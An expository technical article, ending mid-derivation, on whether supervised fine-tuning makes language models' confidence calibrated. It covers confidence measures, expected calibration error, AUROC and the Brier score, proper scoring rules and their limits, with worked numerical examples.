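# Supervised fine-tuning and calibrated confidence in language models: the argument, its conditions and the evidence

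## What calibrated confidence means and what is claimed for supervised fine-tuning

A language model is calibrated when the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. Statisticians and weather forecasters studied calibration for decades before anyone applied it to language models. It matters for these models because their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Several researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning, a standard training method, tends to produce calibrated models, and that the methods developers usually apply afterwards tend to worsen their calibration.

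### Where the probabilities come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability might fall on "Paris", a little on "located", and tiny amounts on everything else. A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Every token in the answer therefore has a probability, but these probabilities may not reflect how likely the answer is to be true.

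In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. They measure its errors with the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with the same loss on a much smaller set of prompts paired with target outputs, such as answers that human labelers wrote. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that SFT for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant built on GPT-3, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

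Preference tuning instead trains a model on which of two answers a person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning does not need human preferences when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt.

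Developers usually apply several of these methods in sequence. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3, an open model family, went through pretraining, SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Researchers can't determine what SFT did by measuring only the released version of a model like this.

### Four ways to read off confidence

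Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least four ways, so the term is ambiguous. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) includes a trivia question that can be used to compare them: "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The answer is Sinclair Lewis, but it is tempting to name Upton Sinclair, another novelist. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

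Suppose first that the prompt lists two options, (A) Upton Sinclair and (B) Sinclair Lewis, and asks for a letter. The model puts 0.72 on "B", 0.08 on "A" and the remaining 0.20 on tokens that are not options at all, such as "The". Dividing by the total for the permitted options gives a label confidence of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. In symbols, if *c*(*y*|*x*) is the raw probability of label *y* for input *x*, the normalised confidence is

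$$\hat{c}(y|x) = \frac{c(y|x)}{\sum_{y'} c(y'|x)}$$

with the sum running over the allowed labels. This only works when there is a short list of labels and the model sees it first. Without the list, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out, the probability scatters over paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

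Self-evaluation confidence can be used for open questions. The model writes its answer, the user asks whether that answer is correct, and the confidence is the probability of "Yes" as the next token divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.57 and "No" has 0.38, the confidence is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. Kadavath and colleagues used an earlier version with lettered True and False options, which they called P(True).

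A third reading is the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to the bare reply "Sinclair Lewis", 0.20 to "It was Sinclair Lewis", 0.15 to a full sentence about Lewis and the prize, and 0.20 to Upton Sinclair in any wording. If it writes the full sentence, the sequence probability is 0.15, even though the replies naming Lewis have a total probability of 0.80. Length also lowers the sequence probability, since twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.36. Some researchers therefore average the log-probability per token, as in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026). That removes much of the penalty on long answers, but the result is no longer the probability of any event, so it has no obvious frequency to match.

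The last approach adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning, which gives 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.80 for Lewis. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers sample many answers and measure the share that agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a second language model reduce each sample to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They then take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* instead groups two samples when a separate model judges that each implies the other.

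The same model's confidence in Sinclair Lewis, on the same question, is therefore 0.90, 0.60, 0.15 or 0.80, depending on whether we measure the probability that it chooses the letter for Lewis, answers "Yes", writes one exact string, or writes any string that names him. These are different events, so a model could be calibrated on one and badly miscalibrated on another.

The differences have consequences. Tan, Sun and colleagues, in *Too Consistent to Detect*, document errors that a model repeats across its samples, so that agreement is high and the answer is wrong anyway. Training can also push the measures apart. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), SFT tended to make average log-probability relatively overconfident for several models, while a score based on how much outputs vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off leaned towards underconfidence. A statement that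 SFT helped or hurt "confidence" is incomplete until it names the measure. (There is also verbalised confidence, where the model simply writes "90%" in its reply. It comes from the text of the answer, and nothing forces it to equal any of the probabilities above.)

### Calibration and how to measure it

The standard definition of calibration goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid's 1982 work on weather forecasts. For every probability *t*, it should rain on a fraction *t* of the days on which the forecaster gives *t* as the probability of rain. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) states the same condition for a model that assigns probability *f*(*x*) to a yes-or-no outcome *y* as E[*y* | *f*(*x*) = *v*] = *v* for every value *v* that the model produces. When there are several possible answers, most studies check only the probability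 of the answer the model rates most likely.

Calibration is a property of a group of answers. If a model gives a single answer with 0.7 confidence, that answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.7 was a mistake. Calibration also depends on the distribution of questions, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress, so a model may be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics.

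The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

For example, a model might answer 200 questions, 100 with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.6. If 80 answers in the first bin and 60 in the second are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

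ECE is easy to compute but can easily mislead, mostly because of the bins. If 70 of the answers at 0.6 in the example were right instead, the model would be overconfident by 0.10 in one group and underconfident by 0.10 in the other, and the ECE would be 0.10. Merging the two groups into one wide bin would make average confidence equal accuracy (both 0.75), so the ECE would drop to zero even though the model hadn't changed. Narrow bins can inflate ECE because they hold fewer answers. With five answers in a bin at 0.9, accuracy can be 0.8 or 1.0 but never 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap. For this reason, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, ECE tends to shrink as the test set grows, which makes it hard to compare models across test sets of different sizes. Lane also notes that ECE can jump when a tiny change in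 one confidence value moves an answer into the next bin.

Bins can have equal widths (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or hold equal numbers of answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE both ways from the same answers and verbalised confidences, and the results differed by up to 0.037. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers give less biased estimates. Switching estimators doesn't fully solve the problem, because according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can recover the true squared-error version of ECE from finite data without some assumption about the model. Kadavath and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. The choice between these types of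 bins might explain a drop in ECE from 0.05 to 0.03, but not one from 0.16 to 0.03.

### Ranking is a different skill

A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

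In the original example there are 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,200 pairs, and 4,000 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can stay the same while the ECE changes. Relabelling every 0.9 as 0.8 lowers the ECE to zero, and inflating the two levels to 0.99 and 0.95 raises it to 0.27, but neither changes the AUROC.

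The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better. Here is the same set of 200 answers under four ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
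| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.279 |
| 0.7 for everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The last row is the base-rate predictor, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Because 70% of the answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Lane describes how the Brier score accounts for this. The score equals reliability (the calibration error, here in squared form) minus resolution (how far accuracy in each group departs from the overall rate) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the data. For the original model, that is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. For the base-rate predictor, reliability and resolution are both zero.

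Authors don't always distinguish calibration from ranking. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" to describe results that test, with AUROC and a related ranking score, whether confidence before reasoning predicts success. These scores measure ranking, so they don't show whether a model succeeds 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8.

### Deciding which answers to check

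The distinction matters in practice to anyone who oversees a model's work and can't check all of it. An overseer with time to check fifty answers a day can pick the fifty with the lowest confidence, and only the ranking matters. But often the overseer has to decide whether an answer needs checking at all. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error adds 50 minutes of repairs later. Skipping the check then adds 50 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, where *p* is the chance that the answer is right, so checking saves time whenever *p* is below 0.9. If answers the model marks 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the overseer will skip checking them, saving 5 minutes on each but losing an average of 10 to repairs.

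The model faces a similar choice between answering and abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t*, award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.9 an error loses 9 points, and answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.9. Xie and colleagues list other uses for a threshold, including deciding when to look up documents, pass a question to a larger model or call in a person. If the probabilities are calibrated, the cutoff for each use can be calculated directly from the penalties and benefits of each option. If they aren't, someone has to find it by trial on questions with known answers, and perhaps again whenever the questions change.

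### The claim for supervised fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues, who work at Amazon's Alexa AI group, set out their version of the claim in March 2026. SFT minimises cross-entropy, which is the same thing as maximum-likelihood estimation: choosing the model under which the training data are most probable. Averaged over the data, the loss can be written as

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(y|x)] = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi) + \text{constant}$$

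where π is the model's distribution and the KL divergence is a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Lowering the loss therefore pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 70% of training examples of some kind carry the label B, the best probability to put on B is 0.7 (cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that the true probability minimises its expected value). And if the training data represent the task, B will be right about 70% of the time in use as well. PPO, GRPO and DPO have no such target, on this account. They move probability towards whatever earns reward or wins comparisons, and the model ends up overconfident.

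The paper states its claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the derivation, it says that maximum likelihood "naturally promotes" calibration, given representative data. In the abstract, it omits that condition and says that SFT yields well-calibrated confidence. In the conclusion, it says that training objectives "fundamentally" determine how reliable confidence is, but a closing statement on limitations adds that the estimates may be unreliable on questions unlike the training data. The derivation could support only the conditional version. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites the paper's account as the mechanism behind overconfidence, though its own tests cover six finished models and don't isolate SFT.

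Kalai and colleagues had made a similar argument about pretraining, calling calibration a natural consequence of the cross-entropy objective. They contrast base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained models, which may depart from that objective. Applying the argument to SFT is a further step, and not everyone groups SFT with pretraining. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes post-training, "usually" SFT followed by RLHF, as significantly degrading the calibration of pretrained models. It treats the two steps together, so it doesn't establish which of them is responsible. Błasiok and colleagues dispute the general principle that minimising a proper loss gives a calibrated predictor. They call it a folklore belief and show that it is false without further conditions.

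Confidence that matches the training data may not match how often the model is right. The two match when each example has a single correct label, because the frequency of the label is then the frequency of the truth. If labelers get a tenth of the examples wrong, a model that matches their labels perfectly will reproduce their mistakes too. For self-evaluation, Xie and colleagues make the two match by training on a mixture of right and wrong answers, with "Yes" or "No" as the target. With free-written answers, the loss applies to exact wordings, so a model can learn how often people write "It was Sinclair Lewis" without learning how often it is right about Nobel laureates.

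## Theory: the maximum-likelihood argument and its assumptions

The proof that expected cross-entropy is lowest when a model predicts the true probabilities takes only a few lines. It is harder to show that the model a developer ends up with is close to this optimum, or that matching the labels makes its answers correct.

### The derivation

For a prompt *x*, let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the true frequency of each label *y*, and let *q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability the model gives it. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the expected loss on that prompt into two parts:

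$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\log q(y|x) = -\sum_y p(y|x)\log p(y|x) + \sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the labels, which measures how much they vary for the same prompt. The second is the KL divergence from *p* to *q*. Averaging over prompts gives

$$L(q) = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The entropy term is the constant in the formula from Xie and colleagues. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes it as an irreducible floor that does not change with more parameters or data. The KL term is the excess loss. It is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so only the true distribution minimizes the loss. The true distribution is also calibrated. For example, 70% of the prompts for which label A has a true probability of 0.7 will carry that label.

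Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 training prompts, of which 70 are labelled A and 30 are labelled B. If it assigns probability *q* to A, its average loss is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This loss is 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, 0.611 at 0.7 and 0.765 at 0.9, and its minimum is at exactly 0.7.

Training reaches this minimum when the examples' upward and downward pushes on the model's output balance. With two labels, that output is a single number, the log-odds of A. Each A example pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 1 − *q*, and each B example pushes them down in proportion to *q*. At *q* = 0.9, the 70 upward pushes of 0.1 add up to 7 and the 30 downward pushes of 0.9 add up to 27, so the probability falls. At *q* = 0.7, both sides add up to 21 and the probability doesn't change.

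A model such as the base-rate predictor can be calibrated without reaching this minimum. Xie and colleagues describe a well-calibrated model more strictly, as one that approximately matches the data distribution.

### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians developed this reasoning to judge human forecasters. A scoring rule scores a forecast from its stated probabilities and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea at least to I. J. Good, who proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that by the 1970s researchers were using proper rules in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Leonard Savage had made them a foundation for the theory of subjective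 probability.

Savage's 1971 paper includes a geometric picture of why proper rules work. For a yes-or-no event, the picture is a convex curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A forecaster who states the probability *q* selects the tangent to the curve at *q*. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is the height of that tangent at *p*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no tangent is higher at *p* than the one that touches the curve there, and the forecaster does best by stating *p*. Gneiting and Raftery proved rigorously that, subject to some technical conditions, every proper rule comes from a curve like this. For the logarithmic score, the curve is negative entropy, and the expected score lost by stating *q* instead of *p* is the KL divergence.

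Some rules that look reasonable aren't proper. One such rule pays forecasters the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. In the 70/30 example, the expected payment is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The logarithmic score is practical for language because it depends only on the probability of the observed outcome. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that it is essentially the only proper score with this property. Computing the Brier score for a whole text would require the probability of every text the model could have written. They also note that matching the true probability of each next token is enough to match the probability of the whole text, because a text's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities.

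Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that forecasters whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated, but this certainty is only their own opinion. For the forecasts to actually be calibrated, Dawid's result requires the forecaster's candidate models to include the true distribution. Oakes (1985) showed why a condition like this is needed by constructing, for any forecaster, a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, it might rain on 80% of the days when the forecast is 30%.

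Gneiting and Raftery treat maximum likelihood as a special case of choosing parameters by a proper score. The estimates converge to the true parameters as the data grow, but this also assumes that some setting of the parameters is true.

### How much calibration a low loss guarantees

No real model reaches zero excess loss, so a useful argument has to cover models that come close. Pinsker's inequality covers them because it guarantees that the probabilities *p* and *q* give to any event differ by at most the square root of half the KL divergence between *p* and *q*. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a general form of the inequality to study generated text.

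To apply it to calibration, take the event that the label is the one the model rates most likely. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between confidence and true frequency on each prompt. Grouping prompts by confidence can only shrink the average gap, because errors in opposite directions cancel. And the average of several square roots is at most the square root of the average. Together these steps give

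$$\text{calibration error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{2}}$$

with the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An excess of 0.02 nats therefore allows a calibration error of at most 0.1. Guaranteeing 0.05 takes an excess of 0.005, so halving the permitted error means quartering the excess. In the 70/30 example, the bound compares with the actual error as follows:

| Probability given to A | Average loss | Excess loss | Actual error | Bound |
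|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.028 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

The bound is nearly exact for small errors and loose for large ones.

Developers can't normally measure the excess, only the total loss. A loss of 0.63 might be a floor of 0.61 plus an excess of 0.02 (a bound of 0.1) or a floor of 0.30 plus an excess of 0.33 (a bound of 0.41). Calculating the floor requires the true distribution, which is what the model is trained to estimate. Collecting many labels for each prompt would help, but most natural prompts occur only once. Braverman and colleagues therefore describe the excess as unknown.

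Researchers can estimate the floor by extrapolation. As models grow, their loss flattens out, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the level it reaches as the entropy of the data. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor for its text at 0.593 bits per byte. The lowest loss it measured was 0.638, from the open model Kimi-K2-Base, and because the floor is uncertain, the study also uses 0.638 as an alternative floor. If the floor is 0.593, Kimi-K2-Base has an excess of about 0.12 nats per four-byte token, and the bound on the error in its next-token probabilities is 0.25. If the floor is 0.638, the bound is zero. The bound is therefore not very informative for even the best model in the comparison.

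When a question has one right answer and the labels are clean, we know that the lowest possible loss is zero. The true distribution puts probability 1 on Sinclair Lewis, so all of the model's loss is excess. An average loss of 0.5 nats on such questions gives a bound of 0.5, which is almost no guarantee. A model that gives Lewis 0.7 because it hasn't learned the fact is far from the global minimum, so an argument about the global minimum gives no reason to trust its 0.7.

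The 70/30 example avoided this problem by assuming that the model can't distinguish the prompts. One can extend the assumption to real questions by treating *x* as the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that questions it can't distinguish share an *x*. The best probability is then the share of correct labels among those questions. But this works only if the rest of the network can turn each representation into its best probability, which has to be argued separately. Błasiok and colleagues note that modern networks are usually far from the ground truth and yet surprisingly well calibrated. They attribute this to local loss optimality, a weaker condition under which no simple adjustment of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

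### What can go wrong on the way to the minimum

The argument holds only if there is enough training data, the model class contains the true distribution, and training reaches the lowest loss. The test data must also be like the training data, and the confidence score must be read from the tokens the model was trained to predict.

Training minimises the loss on a sample, which may differ from the population. With 25 indistinguishable prompts and a true frequency of 0.7 for label A, the share of A labels in the sample will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.09. With five prompts, there is a 17% chance that all are labelled A, and the training loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. Real prompts are mostly distinct, so a large enough model can memorise each label and drive the training loss towards zero whatever the true frequencies are. Błasiok and colleagues avoid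 this problem by assuming that training minimises the loss on the whole population. They consider that reasonable for models trained on each text only once, as in much pretraining. It is less reasonable for SFT, which uses far less data and often makes several passes over it.

Even with unlimited data, training may stop before it reaches the minimum. Suppose a model starts fine-tuning with a probability of 0.99 on A, perhaps because of earlier reinforcement learning, and the true frequency is 0.7. Ten updates using the average gradient, with a step size of 1, lower the probability only to 0.88. The choice of loss also affects how far training gets. Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the logarithmic, spherical and Brier scores. All three are strictly proper, so they share the same optimum, but models trained with the logarithmic score converged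 fastest and performed best, and those trained with the Brier score converged slowest and performed worst.

If the data change after training, a model that fit the old data perfectly will make errors on the new data. For example, a model that correctly learned a probability of 0.7 will be overconfident by 0.3 on prompts for which the frequency is now 0.4. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* gives a general formula for a perfectly trained model's excess loss on new data, which equals the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. In this example, the excess loss is 0.19 nats, and more training on the old data won't reduce it.

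The guarantee also covers only the predictions that were trained. If the targets were answers, the loss did not include the probability of "Yes" after "Is this answer correct?", so any calibration there has to carry over from elsewhere. The probability of a complete answer follows from the trained tokens, but the errors add up. An excess loss of 0.02 nats per token bounds the error at 0.1 for one token, 0.45 for an answer of 20 tokens and 1 for an answer of 100, where the bound is uninformative because an error in probability can't exceed 1.

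Errors also accumulate in practice. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's average number of plausible next words rose from about 24 on real text to 61 on its own long generations. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested base models with up to about 70 billion parameters and found that on ordinary text, large models accumulated error at about the same rate as small ones. On code, larger models did moderately better.

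### A proper loss on a restricted class of models

The remaining assumption is that the model class contains the true distribution. Błasiok and colleagues show what can happen when it doesn't, using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to predict a yes-or-no label from a number *x*. Half of their examples have the label 0, with *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 therefore rises in steps, from 0 when *x* is below −1, to 0.5 between −1 and 1, to 1 above 1.

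Logistic regression can't represent a step function. Its best-fitting curve has a slope of about 1.45 in the log-odds, so the predicted probability rises smoothly from 0.5 at *x* = 0 to 0.81 as *x* approaches 1. But the true probability just below 1 is still 0.5, so only half of the examples given a prediction of about 0.8 there have the label 1. Just above 1, where every label is 1, the curve is underconfident instead. The average gap between predicted and true probability is about 0.12, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a strictly proper loss.

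The same family also contains a perfectly calibrated model, the flat line at 0.5. Minimising the loss moves away from it:

| Model | Expected loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| True staircase (outside the family) | 0.347 | 0 |
| Best logistic curve | 0.424 | 0.12 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

The curve has a lower loss than the flat line because it separates the two classes at the edges, even though this separation causes errors in the middle. Many practitioners have overlooked the possibility that minimising log loss can leave such errors. Błasiok and colleagues quote the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, as claiming that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss.

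Forecasts can still be calibrated when the model class excludes the true distribution. Dawid considers a forecaster who assumes that each day's rain is independent of the last and predicts roughly the overall frequency so far. If rainy days actually tend to follow rainy days, the model is wrong, but its forecasts will still match the overall frequency. The error shows up only when someone checks the days after rain separately.

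A language model with billions of weights is far more flexible in the probabilities it can produce than an S-shaped curve, so the counterexample is not evidence that SFT miscalibrates language models. But it does show that any argument from a proper loss to calibration needs a premise about the class of models. Xie and colleagues include no such premise in their derivation and mention only representative data.

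### Label frequency and correctness

Suppose every assumption holds and the model matches the labels exactly. In SFT on demonstrations, the labels are whatever the labelers wrote. If 70% of them would answer "Upton Sinclair" to the Nobel Prize question, the ideal model gives that answer a probability of 0.7, even though the answer is wrong.

Labeling mistakes can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Suppose labelers get 10% of the answers wrong on a set of two-option questions, and a model matches the distribution of their labels exactly. If the mistakes are random slips, 90% of the labels on each question are right. The model then prefers the right option on every question but gives it a probability of 0.9, so it is underconfident by 0.1. If instead all the labelers share a misconception about one question in ten, the model gives their answer a probability of 1 on every question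 and is right on 90% of them, so it is overconfident by 0.1.

Questions with several acceptable answers cause a different mismatch. If labelers asked to name a French city write "Paris" 40% of the time and other French cities the rest of the time, the ideal model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.4, although that answer is certainly correct.

These mismatches disappear when the input is a question and a proposed answer, and the label records whether that answer is right. The derivation then applies unchanged, and the loss is minimized by predicting the probability that the answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines proper scoring rules in this setting, with log loss as its example. *ConfTuner* (2025) also uses correctness as the outcome, but applies a Brier score to the model's probabilities over confidence levels from 0 to 100.

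*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines both kinds of target in a method called CalibSFT. The method trains the model to imitate reasoning and answers only from correct responses, since imitating incorrect ones would teach wrong solutions. It trains the stated confidence on both correct and incorrect responses, because if the right judgement in training were always "Yes", the model would minimise its loss by always saying "Yes".

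The proportion of right answers in the training data also has to be close to the proportion in use. If half the training answers are wrong and the model can't tell them from the right ones, it will learn a confidence of 0.5. If 80% of its answers are then right in use, it will be underconfident by 0.3. The person or program that grades the answers has to be accurate too, or the model will learn the probability that the grader approves an answer rather than the probability that the answer is right.

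### Log-likelihood after pretraining

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) question whether developers should minimise cross-entropy in SFT at all. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, they argue that the classical optimality of cross-entropy applies to models trained from scratch, and that post-training may violate the assumptions behind it. A pretrained model already has useful expectations about the task, and the demonstrations may run to thousands of tokens, some of them noise. Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the tokens the model gave the lowest probability. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, those tokens may be quirks of the writer that aren't worth copying.

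Li and colleagues compared cross-entropy with losses that give less weight to unlikely tokens. One is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the target token. Another is cross-entropy that ignores every token with a probability below 0.2. In mathematics, where pretraining had prepared the models well, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B with cross-entropy gave an average accuracy of 22.7% across five benchmarks. The 1 − *p* loss gave 36.5%, and ignoring unlikely tokens gave 38.2%. On medical reasoning, 1 − *p* and cross-entropy performed about equally well. Cross-entropy did better on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, where pretraining had helped little.

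These gains in accuracy come from losses that don't reward true probabilities. The 1 − *p* loss is the improper linear score in another form. In the 70/30 example, it gives every A example and every B example a push of the same size, so the A examples always outweigh the B examples and the probability of A climbs towards 1. The loss with a cutoff has a similar flaw when one label is rare. If A is the label 90% of the time, training raises its probability past 0.8, so B falls below 0.2 and the B examples drop out of the loss. With only A examples left, the probability of A climbs past 0.9 towards 1. A developer who adopts either loss to improve accuracy can no longer use the maximum-likelihood argument to support a claim of calibration, even though the training is still supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

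## Theory: calibration when the loss has no easy improvement left

Suppose a model gives 0.7 confidence to its answers on 1,000 questions, including the one about Sinclair Lewis and the Nobel Prize, and only 600 of them are right. Someone who knew nothing about the subjects could lower the loss by changing every 0.7 to 0.6. If training leaves no improvement this easy, answers marked 0.7 must be right about 70% of the time, even though the model never learned who won the prize. Błasiok and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem.

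Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 is an example of post-processing, in which the new probability depends only on the old one. Post-processing can't treat two answers differently if the model gave both 0.7, so it adds no knowledge of the subject. A model is locally loss-optimal when no post-processing function from a stated family would lower its expected loss. This differs from the usual local minimum in machine learning, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss.

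The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to "yes" for input *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no. For self-evaluation, *x* is a question with a proposed answer, and *y* is 1 if that answer is right.

### The exact version

For any strictly proper loss ℓ, *f* is perfectly calibrated if and only if every post-processing function κ satisfies

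$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

To prove this, suppose first that *f* is calibrated, and take all the inputs to which it gives some probability *v*. The outcome is yes for a fraction *v* of them. Post-processing has to give the whole group the same number, κ(*v*). Because the loss is proper, no number has a lower expected loss on this group than *v*, so κ can't lower the loss in any group or overall.

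Now suppose *f* isn't calibrated, so for some of its predictions the true frequency of yes differs from the stated probability. Let κ replace each prediction with the true frequency of yes in its group. Because the loss is strictly proper, this lowers the loss in every miscalibrated group and leaves it unchanged in the others, so the overall loss falls.

The proof does not require the model to be accurate or its class to contain the truth. For example, a model that always predicts the base rate passes the test, because no other constant prediction has a lower loss.

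The result also explains why logistic regression failed on the two overlapping classes. Each prediction on the fitted curve belongs to exactly one value of *x*, so post-processing could lower the loss by turning the curve into the true staircase, which logistic regression can't produce by itself. Decision trees don't have this problem. A tree sorts inputs into leaves and gives each leaf a probability, so post-processing only changes the leaves' probabilities and produces another tree of the same shape. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect trees to be calibrated after even fairly weak optimisation.

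### Measuring how far a model is from the condition

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so the theorem has to restrict the post-processing functions, because arbitrary ones can greatly reduce the loss of a model that is almost calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a 0.49 probability of yes for half of its inputs, where the outcome is always no, and 0.51 for the other half, where it is always yes. A function that sends 0.49 to 0 and 0.51 to 1 would reduce the loss to zero, and the ECE is 0.49 if the two predictions fall in separate bins. Yet moving each prediction by 0.01, to 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated, since half of all the outcomes are yes.

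Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments. They write the new probability as κ(*v*) = *v* + η(*v*) and require that the adjustments to two predictions differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. (Mathematicians call such a function η 1-Lipschitz.) The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gradual adjustment can achieve:

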